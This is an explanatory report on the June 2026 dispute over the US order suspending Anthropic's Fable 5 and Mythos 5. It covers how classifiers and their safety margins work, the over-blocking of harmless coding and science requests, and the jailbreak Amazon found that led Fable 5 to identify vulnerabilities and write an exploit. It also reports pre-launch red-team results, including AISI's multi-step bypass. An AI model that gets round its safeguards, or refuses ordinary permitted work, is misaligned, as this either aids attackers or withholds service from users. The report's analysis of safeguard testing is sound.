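# Conflicts between AI developers and governments over restricting a model

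## How AI models are supplied and restricted

The developer of a large AI model sets limits on who may use it and for what. A government may find those limits too loose or too strict, and it has its own ways to change them. In this report, a *restriction* is any limit on a model's availability or use, from blocking one type of request to withdrawing the model entirely.

A government may want a model restricted more or less than its developer does. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic then took both models offline for everyone. Earlier that year, by contrast, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

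A government acts as a regulator when it tries to stop a product, and it needs a law that lets it give the order. When it wants limits removed, it is usually a customer, and the seller may refuse. It can then threaten to buy elsewhere or to shut the seller out of government work. Anthropic faced both kinds of pressure between February and June 2026, and its share prospectus lists both as risks to its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

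### From the developer's servers to the user

Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers called its weights. As the law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. Some developers publish their weights, and nobody can then recall the copies. Anthropic keeps its weights private and sells access to a *hosted model*, which runs on the developer's or a cloud company's servers. Users reach it over the internet without holding a copy. Every request goes to a server, so whoever runs the server can inspect the request, refuse it, or stop answering altogether. Most of the restrictions below depend on the model being hosted.

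The most direct way to use a hosted model is through the developer's own product. Anthropic, for example, offers the chat service Claude.ai and the programming tool Claude Code, which people mostly pay for by subscription.

Businesses more often use the *API*, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a hosted model. An insurer's claims system might automatically send every incoming letter to the model and file the summary it returns. The software has to specify which model to use, and the customer pays by the token, a short piece of text. Fable 5 launched at $10 per million tokens sent and $50 per million received. If the named model stops responding, the insurer's system stops summarising letters unless its programmers have set up a backup model.

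Many customers prefer to buy AI models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, where they already have accounts, security approvals and spending commitments. These cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). The company that sells access to a model does not always run it. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers Claude in two ways. On Amazon Bedrock, according to AWS's documentation, AWS operates the system, sets the usage limits and is the only company that processes the customer's data. On the Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic operates the system and sets the limits, while the customer signs in and pays through AWS. Microsoft also offers two versions, one on its own Azure infrastructure and one on Anthropic's, but Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*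 describes both as services that Anthropic operates.

Anthropic blurred the division further with Fable 5 by requiring that prompts and answers be kept for 30 days, including on other companies' platforms, so that it could look for misuse. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher quoted by InfoQ (2026), objected that Bedrock's whole value had been its position as "the neutral place between companies and model providers". Customers in finance or health care had chosen it for that reason.

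The longest supply route runs through another firm's product. GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, sells a programming assistant called Copilot that lets users pick a model from a menu. GitHub added Fable 5 on launch day, 9 June, but left it off by default for business customers (GitHub, 2026). Their administrators had to switch it on, which meant accepting the 30-day retention. A programmer at such a firm could use Fable 5 only as long as Anthropic, GitHub and the employer all kept it available. On 12 June, GitHub added a note at the top of its announcement that it had suspended Fable 5 everywhere in Copilot following Anthropic's statement. The other Claude models continued to work.

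### Safeguards, classifiers and jailbreaks

A *safeguard* is any measure meant to stop people from misusing a model. Developers combine several, expecting that each will sometimes fail but that an attacker will seldom get past them all. This is usually called defence in depth. Anthropic trains its models to decline dangerous requests, and it retains data so that it can search past traffic for patterns of abuse.

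The *classifier* comes between those two. It is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competitor. When a classifier detects such a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice of the switch. Anthropic said in its launch post that this happens in under 5% of sessions. That average doesn't reflect what a biologist would experience, because Anthropic chose to divert most requests about biology and chemistry for the time being.

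Classifiers miss some dangerous requests and block some harmless ones, and a developer can miss fewer dangerous requests by accepting more blocks on harmless ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifier blocks even though they are probably harmless. The company made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and it may include a student's request for help with an ordinary bug.

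A *jailbreak* is a technique that gets past a model's safeguards, for instance an unusual wording that a classifier does not recognise. A *narrow* jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a *universal* one unlocks a whole class of them, such as every kind of help with breaking into computers. Jailbreaks also differ in severity, since a single unlocked behaviour may be trivial or very dangerous. Anthropic therefore uses a separate category, the *minor* jailbreak, for techniques that reach only into the safety margin or slightly beyond it, where the answers do little or no harm. Anthropic holds that no developer can currently prevent all jailbreaks, and that the practical aim is to keep them narrow or make them slow and expensive to find.

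These categories come from a company with a product to defend, but they are useful because much of the June conflict was about which category one particular technique belonged in.

### One model, two products

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic released them together at the same price, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also reported that the underlying model is identical. Fable 5 went on general sale with all the classifiers running. Mythos 5 went to members of Project Glasswing, a programme Anthropic had used since April to give selected security teams and infrastructure providers an earlier model of this class for defensive work. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for these members because teams that look for flaws in their own software need the help that the classifiers block.

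Mythos 5 still has other safeguards, which Anthropic can lift selectively. Anthropic planned a second programme for biomedical researchers that would remove the biology and chemistry blocks but keep the cybersecurity blocks.

According to Anthropic, Fable 5 performs as well as Mythos 5 in any session where no classifier is triggered. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards would therefore give outsiders roughly the capabilities that Anthropic otherwise reserves for approved partners, while a narrow jailbreak would give them far less. The June order may have named both products because they share a model, although the jailbreak that prompted it involved only Fable 5.

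### Five kinds of restriction

The table runs from the mildest restriction to the most severe.

| Restriction | Who can impose it | Who notices |
|---|---|---|
| Use forbidden by contract | Developer, cloud host or reseller, in terms the customer accepts | The customer's lawyers; an end user perhaps only after breaking the rule |
| Request blocked by a classifier | Whoever runs the safeguards, normally the developer | The person who sent the request, if the product shows a notice |
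| Access limited to approved users | Developer or reseller; an employer, for its own staff; a government, through a licence requirement | The people left out |
| Suspension | Developer, cloud host or reseller; a government, where the law allows it | Every user, at once |
| Withdrawal | The same parties as for suspension | Every user, usually after a warning |

A contractual ban doesn't change the software, so it works only if the customer respects it, or if the developer can detect a breach and is willing to cut the customer off. For example, one set of Anthropic's terms for schools permits only educational use and lets the company end access if it believes there is misuse, but a teacher who asked the model for help with a private tax return would probably still get an answer. The Pentagon dispute began over limits of this kind, whereas the June order required the developer to turn something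 off, which is one reason the two look so different.

A developer that uses a classifier enforces the limit itself, on each request. A government cannot directly set how strict the classifier is, but it can press the developer to make it stricter. Anthropic tightened the limit with a new classifier before Fable 5 returned, and acknowledged that it would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Most users will not learn what prompted these small interruptions.

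Approval lists are more visible. Microsoft shows Mythos 5 in its catalogue as a "gated research preview" beside Fable 5, so customers can see the product without being able to use it. The Commerce Department's order was formally the same type of restriction, since it shut out only foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality as they connected, and the order took effect immediately, so the company suspended both products for all users. The severity of a restriction can therefore depend as much on which users the developer can technically separate as on what the government asked for.

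Withdrawal is meant to last, which makes it more severe than a suspension that may be lifted, but it is routine in this industry and often does less damage. On 31 July 2026 GitHub (2026) announced that it would drop six models from Copilot on 1 September, four of them Anthropic's. It suggested a replacement for each and let individual subscribers on annual plans keep one of the six. Customers had a month to test the alternatives, and a model that one reseller drops may remain on sale elsewhere. When the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two products in June, customers had a few hours at most, because the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and both products were gone that evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected to "recalling" a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That figure presumably counts everyone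 who could have used Fable 5, since the model had been out for three days.

### Whose interests differ

The *developer* wants to sell its model and to avoid being the company whose model helped cause a disaster. Anthropic's legal form reflects this tension. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic tells prospective investors that, as a public benefit corporation, it must weigh its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI.

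*Investors* want a return, and a restriction in either direction can reduce it. They have little say, because after the share sale the founders' company will hold 50.1% of the general stockholder vote and an independent trust can choose a majority of the board. Days after the June order, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that anyone betting on AI companies should have expected government intervention.

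The government includes several offices that may disagree with one another. The Commerce Department issued the June order, and it also contains the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models and their safeguards. The Pentagon buys AI services. Other officials worry about the standing of the American AI industry, which a long ban on a leading model could hurt.

The *cloud host*'s interests are the hardest to determine. Amazon and Google each own part of Anthropic, supply it with computing power and resell its models (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). Google also sells a competing model. A restriction on Claude costs a host some resale income and may lower the value of its stake, but a host with a rival model may also gain the customers who leave. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak that led to the June order. Amazon's roles do not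 show which interest mattered most to the company, or whether any did beyond ordinary security work.

*Business customers* want a service that stays available and keeps their data confidential. They have power over the developer because most can leave. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many contracts let the customer cut back or quit with little or no notice.

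The *end user* often has no contract with the developer. A programmer who uses Copilot at work, for example, gets it through an employer, which has a contract with GitHub, which has one with Anthropic. On 12 June, that programmer lost access to Fable 5 in the middle of a task and had no direct way to complain to those who made the decision.

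## How a warning became an order in June 2026

Fable 5 went on sale on Tuesday 9 June 2026, and by about ten o'clock on Friday night nobody could use it. In between, Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary about it, officials demanded that Anthropic act, and the commerce secretary sent the company a letter. That outline is fairly secure, but the two sides disagree about what happened on Friday before the letter arrived, and most of what reporters have learned about those hours comes from anonymous sources.

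### Distrust before the launch

Officials already doubted Anthropic's judgement about who should have its strongest models. In April the company had given an earlier Mythos model to 12 American technology and finance firms through Project Glasswing, and then, in consultation with US security agencies, to about 40 more US software companies. Anthropic then sent the government a list of 111 further organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The company later told officials that it had added about 50 others. The Washington Post reported that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China.

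Anthropic cut off the firm's access. The White House says it threatened Anthropic with export controls at this point, a couple of weeks before the June order. An *export control* legally requires a government licence to send certain goods, software or technology to foreigners. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company revoked access without any such threat.

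The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence for the US government, was also pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, the Post reported. If so, part of the government already wanted export controls before anyone had jailbroken the new model, and Amazon's finding provided an opportunity to impose them. Herrera and Nolan do not say whether the NSA examined that finding itself. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* calls the finding "the last straw", but it also notes that the Post's sources were anonymous and that the paper's owner, Jeff Bezos, is Amazon's executive chairman. Amazon benefits from a story that traces the order to something other than its tip, which is a reason for caution but not evidence that the story is wrong.

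Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that, according to one source close to Anthropic, the company notified the government several times about the planned release and the government did not object. In *They screwed us*, Anthropic goes further and says it had "explicit approval", which would make the order much harder to defend. An administration official answered that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic does not deny that it knew. It said at the launch that some jailbreaks were likely, but it considered the release safe enough regardless.

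### Amazon's warning

Amazon's researchers were stress-testing Fable 5 in its first days on sale when they found prompts that made it give information about cyberattacks that its safeguards should have blocked. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had a call with White House officials about something else. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy mentioned the finding and that the officials encouraged him to take it to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos, largely because AI-assisted hacking could damage the financial system.

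Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He described the jailbreak and said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, but the administration acted against only one developer. An official later explained to Axios that no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos.

In this version, which comes from people familiar with Amazon, the tip was almost an accident and Anthropic was not its only target. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico report in which a source familiar with Amazon's discussions says the government had asked the company for feedback on the new model. That would make Amazon closer to an invited tester. Both accounts could be true, since officials might have asked for feedback in general terms before Jassy happened to be on the phone.

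Amazon may not have been the only company to raise concerns. Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, but doesn't name them or describe what they reported. Reuters also describes Jassy as one of several technology leaders who raised concerns, in a story carried by Arab News as *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026). On Friday night, Anthropic believed that the government had received one potential jailbreak. The other callers may have been passing on general worries, or the officials may have known of problems that they didn't describe to Anthropic.

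Amazon has never confirmed the calls. Its spokesperson said only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. According to GeekWire, The Information first reported the calls, citing two people familiar with the conversations. The finding itself is better documented. When the government lifted the order at the end of June, Anthropic said publicly that the order had followed a report by Amazon researchers (MLex, 2026).

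Amazon may have warned Anthropic before it warned the government. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic" and place this before Jassy's call, but they give no time or source for it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the Friday night, offers some indirect support. The company wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence, but that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order. Someone other than the government therefore probably supplied the report, and Amazon is the obvious candidate. Anthropic didn't say in the statement when it received the report. If it arrived by Thursday, Anthropic's engineers had perhaps a day to study the technique before officials called, but if it arrived on Friday afternoon, Amodei was defending the model after only an hour or two of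 checking.

### Friday 12 June

An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early on Friday trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and told the company it had 90 minutes to take Fable and Mythos down because of a "national security threat", without giving further details.

Counting from 1 p.m., the 90 minutes ended at 2:30. Officials later portrayed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as aloof and unavailable when the White House called. Anthropic replied that he was on the phone within 75 minutes (Kahn, 2026, *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government*). If that count began with the 1 p.m. call, Amodei joined by 2:15, with perhaps 15 minutes left.

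Amodei had several calls with senior officials after Amazon's warning. He argued that the bypass was narrow, and Bessent told him he was making a bad decision, according to the Politico reporting that Nolan summarises. The Anthropic source told Axios that the company's leaders kept talking to the administration after learning that it would impose export rules.

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., nearly three hours after the deadline described by the Anthropic source. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told the company it needed government approval before giving any user abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, access to either model, and warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic said he gave no specific details of the security concern. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access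 After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Formally, the ban on foreign use still allowed Anthropic to sell both models to Americans. According to a reporter's post, *New nugget in our latest story on the Anthropic Fable saga*, Amodei learned of the ban that Friday and told Lutnick, "This means we can't have the model out." Lutnick replied, "That's the point." If the quotation is accurate, the commerce secretary understood that the ban would remove the model for everyone, and wanted that result. Anthropic had both models offline by about 10 p.m.

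### Two accounts of the refusal

David Sacks gave the fullest on-the-record official account the next day. Sacks is a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology and was formerly the administration's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. He wrote on X that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a jailbreak, that the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. The administration then issued the export control "reluctantly", according to the post as quoted by Tom's Hardware. Sacks had publicly attacked Anthropic for months, and in the reported parts of the post he did not say whether he had been on the calls.

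*White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one person familiar with the matter, who said officials acted partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

| Point | Officials and people close to them | Anthropic and people close to it | How well supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the talks | Hours of requests, beginning early on Friday | A call at 1 p.m. with a 90-minute deadline and no earlier warning | Contested; anonymous sources on both sides |
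| What officials asked for | Fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model | Take both models down | Sacks is on the record; Anthropic's version is anonymous |
| What they disclosed | That Fable 5 had a jailbreak | At first only a "national security threat"; later, verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak | Anthropic is on the record about the verbal evidence, but not about the first call |
| Amodei's answer | He refused to fix or withdraw it | The company did not refuse to resolve the issue | Contested, though the two answers may concern different requests |
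| Amodei's availability | Aloof and hard to reach | On the phone within 75 minutes | Officials are anonymous; Anthropic disputes them openly |
| Chinese access | Part of the reason for the order | Officials never raised it in these talks | One anonymous source against a company spokesperson; both may be right |

Some of the disagreement between these accounts may come from loose wording. More than four hours passed between 1 p.m. and the arrival of the letter, so officials who spent that time on the phone could honestly describe hours of requests, and an Anthropic employee who heard "90 minutes" in the first call could honestly describe an ultimatum. The word "early" is harder to explain this way. If officials were pressing Anthropic on Friday morning, the company had more warning than its sources say. Call records would settle the question, but neither side has published any.

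The officials' account also has a weak point. They say they talked to Anthropic for hours but could not reach Amodei. These claims can both be true if they spent the morning talking to other staff, but then he can hardly have been refusing them all that time. A week later, Trump told Axios that Amodei "responded to us very quickly", according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the complaint about his availability, though Trump may have meant how quickly Anthropic obeyed the order.

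The two sides also use "refuse" to mean different things. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic at first dismissed the problem as unreal and declined to act on it. The source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue, but that denial does not cover refusing to withdraw the model. According to Kahn's summary, Politico reported that Amodei turned down a request to pull Fable 5 voluntarily, which is consistent with the model still running when the letter came. It is unclear whether the company offered anything short of withdrawal, such as a tighter classifier or a pause on security-related requests. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a move to "fix or pause access" would have prevented the order, which suggests that even a partial offer might have been enough.

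### Why Anthropic did not withdraw the model

According to the Anthropic source, company officials argued during the calls that the jailbreak was relatively simple, that people could get the same results from other models, and that it exposed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. If they were right, withdrawing Fable 5 would have inconvenienced its users without hindering attackers much.

In its statement that night, Anthropic added reasons of another kind. It said that nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result, and argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A company that believed this had a motive to wait for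 an order even if it could have withstood a short pause, because withdrawing voluntarily would have conceded that an unexplained phone call was sufficient. But Anthropic published these arguments after the order, so they do not establish what Amodei told Bessent at the time.

Sacks gave a less flattering explanation, that Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Anthropic did have money at stake, having launched its flagship product that week. But this is Sacks's interpretation of the company's motive, and Albergotti's report of the post includes no quote from Amodei that would confirm it.

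None of these accounts describes Anthropic telling the government that it owed its customers continued service. In its statement, the company apologised to customers for the disruption, but this came after the decision. It also objected that recalling a product with so many users was disproportionate, but did not cite any contract or promised notice period as an obstacle. Its executives may have raised such duties on the phone, as the public has only short summaries of those calls, mostly from people with a side to defend. On the available evidence, though, obligations to customers were not among the reasons for keeping Fable 5 online.

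### What a request, a deadline and an order each change

Because the government had only made a request, Anthropic could have withdrawn Fable 5, limited it, or kept it running while its engineers investigated, without breaking any export rule. But each side lacked information the other had. The officials had Amazon's warning, perhaps the other companies' calls, and a suspicion about China that Anthropic says they never mentioned to it. Anthropic knew how its safeguards worked and could test whether other models gave the same answers. With more trust, the officials might have accepted Anthropic's comparison, and Anthropic might have assumed that they had grounds they could not share. After the quarrel over the Korean firm, neither side had much reason to give the other the benefit of the doubt.

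A deadline creates no legal duty by itself, but it limits how much the developer can investigate. If Anthropic had Amazon's prompts, it could run them on a few models in 90 minutes. It probably could not have designed and tested a new classifier in that time, so the choice Sacks describes, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, was in practice only whether to withdraw it. The deadline also meant that at 2:30 p.m. a company that was still checking would have looked to officials much like one that had refused, which may explain part of the quarrel over what Amodei said.

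The government learned from the deadline that Anthropic would not act on a verbal warning, so it had to use its legal powers or let the matter drop. Senior White House officials told Politico that the export controls were a last resort, while the source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had received no earlier communication of a security threat. A developer can't tell during a call whether an official is opening a negotiation or completing the last step before an order.

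Once the letter arrived, Anthropic had to comply that night, whatever it thought of the jailbreak. It publicly disputed the finding, but it now risked prosecution if it kept supplying the model to any foreign national without approval. After receiving the letter, Anthropic could tell customers that the government had required the withdrawal. But it could have ended a voluntary pause when its own engineers were satisfied. From 5:21 p.m. on Friday, it needed the Commerce Department's approval to put Fable 5 back on sale to the same users.

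## Judging whether a safety finding justifies a restriction

Outsiders know Amazon's report on Fable 5 mainly through two readers, Anthropic and a security expert it consulted. Both say Amazon's researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities, flaws an attacker could use. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote an exploit, code that shows how to take advantage of a flaw.

The expert, Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, writes in the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with publicly recorded flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws themselves. They therefore knew about the flaws in advance, and by her account the exercise exposed no previously unknown weakness in software that people rely on. Turning the model's output into working test scripts took several more manual steps.

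Anthropic's account changed. On 12 June the company described a few "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and did not mention an exploit. It first mentioned one in its post of 30 June, after two weeks of reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. Moussouris mentions test scripts but no exploit. The scripts and the exploit may be the same thing, because a script that checks whether a flaw is gone often works by attempting the attack. Even so, Anthropic's label for the whole finding, "routine defensive cybersecurity work", fits the vulnerabilities better than the exploit, because under its published rules for Fable 5 the classifiers should block exploit development.

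### What the tests before launch had shown

Anthropic had already published evidence that skilled people could get past Fable 5's safeguards. The *System Card* (2026), released with the model, describes several teams' attempts to make Fable 5 complete attack tasks, such as writing ransomware or breaking into a target system. Anthropic chose tasks that its older Opus models could usually do, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards and not the model's lack of ability.

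The largest test was a public contest that Anthropic ran with the security company Gray Swan. It drew about 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours of work, and produced two jailbreaks, each for a single simple task. But the contestants attacked Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards rather than Fable 5, and they could not automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block. A private contest on Fable 5 received 2,000 submissions, none successful. Anthropic also built an automated attacker that could rewind conversations. It completed 5% of a set of short tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7.

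Professional testers with more freedom did better. Trajectory Labs got Opus 4.8 with Fable-style safeguards to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser, although adapting the method to the launch version took five days. Within a few hours of testing the final safeguards on Fable 5, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was getting answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, it could sometimes take the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a complete one. AISI cautioned that these results were interim and that the time they took did not measure the strength of the safeguards. In its launch post, Anthropic called AISI's results progress towards a universal jailbreak.

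Amazon's finding therefore resembles something Anthropic had disclosed three days before the order, and AISI's result went further. This makes the finding harder to see as a sudden emergency. It also makes Anthropic's 12 June statement, that nobody had shown it a concerning jailbreak with a harmful result, seem too generous to the company. AISI's multi-step jailbreak sounds concerning, so the statement is accurate only if "harmful result" means damage outside a test, or if Anthropic was counting only reports made since the launch.

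### How the safety margin works

Fable 5's cybersecurity filter has two stages. A *probe*, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model. The filter combines both results to determine whether to block the conversation. In July, Anthropic published the four categories of request it wants the filter to distinguish.

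| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, simulated break-ins, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
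| Benign use | Debugging, log analysis, security training | Allow; any block is a mistake |

The safety margin mostly falls in the low-risk category, and it helps against jailbreaks. Suppose, for illustration, that the filter gives each request a danger score from 0 to 100, and real harm begins at 70. If the filter blocks at 70, a disguise that lowers the score by 10 points lets through a harmful request that scores 75. If the filter blocks at 40, the same disguise lets through only requests between 40 and 50, which are harmless. An attacker would need to lower the score by more than 30 points to get anything dangerous. However, the filter would also block every honest request between 40 and 70.

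In these terms, someone who breaches the margin gets an answer Anthropic would have been willing to give if its filter were more precise, while someone who breaches the core protection gets something Anthropic never wanted Fable 5 to supply. Anthropic places Amazon's technique in the margin. Its category of minor jailbreaks also covers some "ambiguously harmful behavior" just beyond the margin, and the exploit probably belongs there.

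The scale works only if the filter can judge how dangerous an answer will be, however, and that is often difficult with vulnerabilities. Two people can send identical requests about two different files, one containing a textbook mistake and the other a flaw that only a top specialist would notice. Anthropic wants to allow many requests of the first kind and block the second, but they differ only in the code. The filter checks answers as well as requests, which should help. Still, a technique demonstrated only on simple flaws might also work on difficult ones, and would then reach past the margin.

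### What weaker models and outside experts showed

Anthropic answered the finding mainly by running the same exercises on other models. It reported on 30 June that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It also said that all the models it tested could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. These were Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, so the exploit was not difficult if Haiku could write it.

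Anthropic ran these tests itself and did not report success rates or numbers of attempts in its post. A model that succeeds once in 20 tries "could" do the task but is much less useful to an attacker than one that succeeds every time. The omission probably matters little for such a simple exercise, though Anthropic could easily have published the rates.

Moussouris reached a similar conclusion from the paper itself. She considers what Fable 5 did to be ordinary defensive work, in which someone finds a flaw, fixes it and tests the fix. She also argued that Anthropic could not remove the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. Moussouris created the Pentagon's first bug bounty programme and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, but she told The Atlantic that it was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Kahn cautions,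 however, that a process that helps a defender find flaws could also help an attacker find them.

A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the administration also saw her as a "radical Democrat", and that Anthropic's decision to consult her had made matters worse. This distrust may explain why her review carried little weight in Washington, but it doesn't show that her technical argument is wrong.

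A wider group of security professionals then sided with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* (2026), which about 100 people had signed by 15 June. The signatories told the commerce secretary that GPT-5.5, Opus, Sonnet and Kimi could all replicate the capabilities in Amazon's research. Many of them use such models every day, so their opinion of which capabilities are ordinary deserves respect. But the letter is weak evidence about Amazon's finding in particular. Moussouris noted that her colleagues had not read the paper, and the letter presents its account as the signatories' "understanding".

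According to Anthropic, government researchers at CAISI also tested both the original safeguards and their replacement, and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI had relevant experience, having found weaknesses in earlier Anthropic classifiers on Opus 4 and 4.1. Its praise for the original safeguards is also awkward for its parent department, Commerce. But the wording is Anthropic's, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* relies on the same announcement. Strong safeguards can still have a serious hole, so CAISI's reported view does not settle how bad this one was.

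### Why officials considered Mythos a different case

The officials' main public argument is that anyone who could remove Fable 5's safeguards would have Mythos 5. Amodei replied in three calls that the bypass did not unlock the model in this way, according to Politico reporting cited in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*.

Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks had made a similar point in SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, when Fable 5 came out. He called the model's protections "speed bumps rather than barricades" because they are layered on top of a capability that remains in the model. He thought they could slow attackers but were unlikely to stop those with time, resources and motivation.

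Anthropic's own measurements support the officials' view of how unusual the model is. Mythos 5 was only slightly better than Opus 4.8 at reproducing a known vulnerability from a description, succeeding 83.8% of the time compared with 78.1%. But it turned a Firefox crash into a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. AISI also judged that Mythos 5 could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside them, and did so more proficiently than any publicly available model AISI had tested.

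These figures are hard to reconcile with the open letter's claim that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding and weaponising flaws. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 does this more effectively than any other model. But the figures also explain the results of the comparison tests. Most of what Amazon demonstrated was finding known flaws, and weaker models are nearly as good at that. They are much worse at building difficult exploits, but the one exploit in the report was easy enough for Haiku to build.

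The officials would have a much stronger case if someone had removed the safeguards altogether. AInauten's *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks*, a summary of reporting by WIRED, mentions that the NSA found ways to disable them. It doesn't indicate how many tasks these methods made possible, and Anthropic maintains that the effects of the jailbreaks were minimal. If the NSA did find a general method, the public argument about Amazon's report was partly irrelevant. Without details, the claim is little more than a reason to want an independent test.

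### What the new classifier achieved

While Fable 5 was offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier to target the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. This counts against Moussouris's prediction that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour. Her other prediction, that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders, was more accurate, because the classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often.

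Anthropic did not say how many more. Fable 5 was already strict before the change. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, complained at launch that it refused even to read a blog post on the subject. Vals AI, an evaluation company, measured the effect of refusals in other fields. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93% on a set of graduate-level science questions when Opus 4.8 answered the ones it refused, but 56% when refusals counted as failures. Counting refusals as failures made almost no difference to its score on Vals AI's overall index. Over-blocking therefore has a very large effect on people who work in a flagged field, even though its average effect is small.

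The security benefit is harder to estimate. The 99% figure applies to one technique, and an attacker who knows that it no longer works will try another. A blocked request also goes to Opus 4.8, which can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit, according to the comparison tests in Anthropic's own evidence. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block it, the user may get much the same answer. The new classifier therefore makes most sense as a precaution against someone using the technique on harder problems, where Fable 5 would have an advantage.

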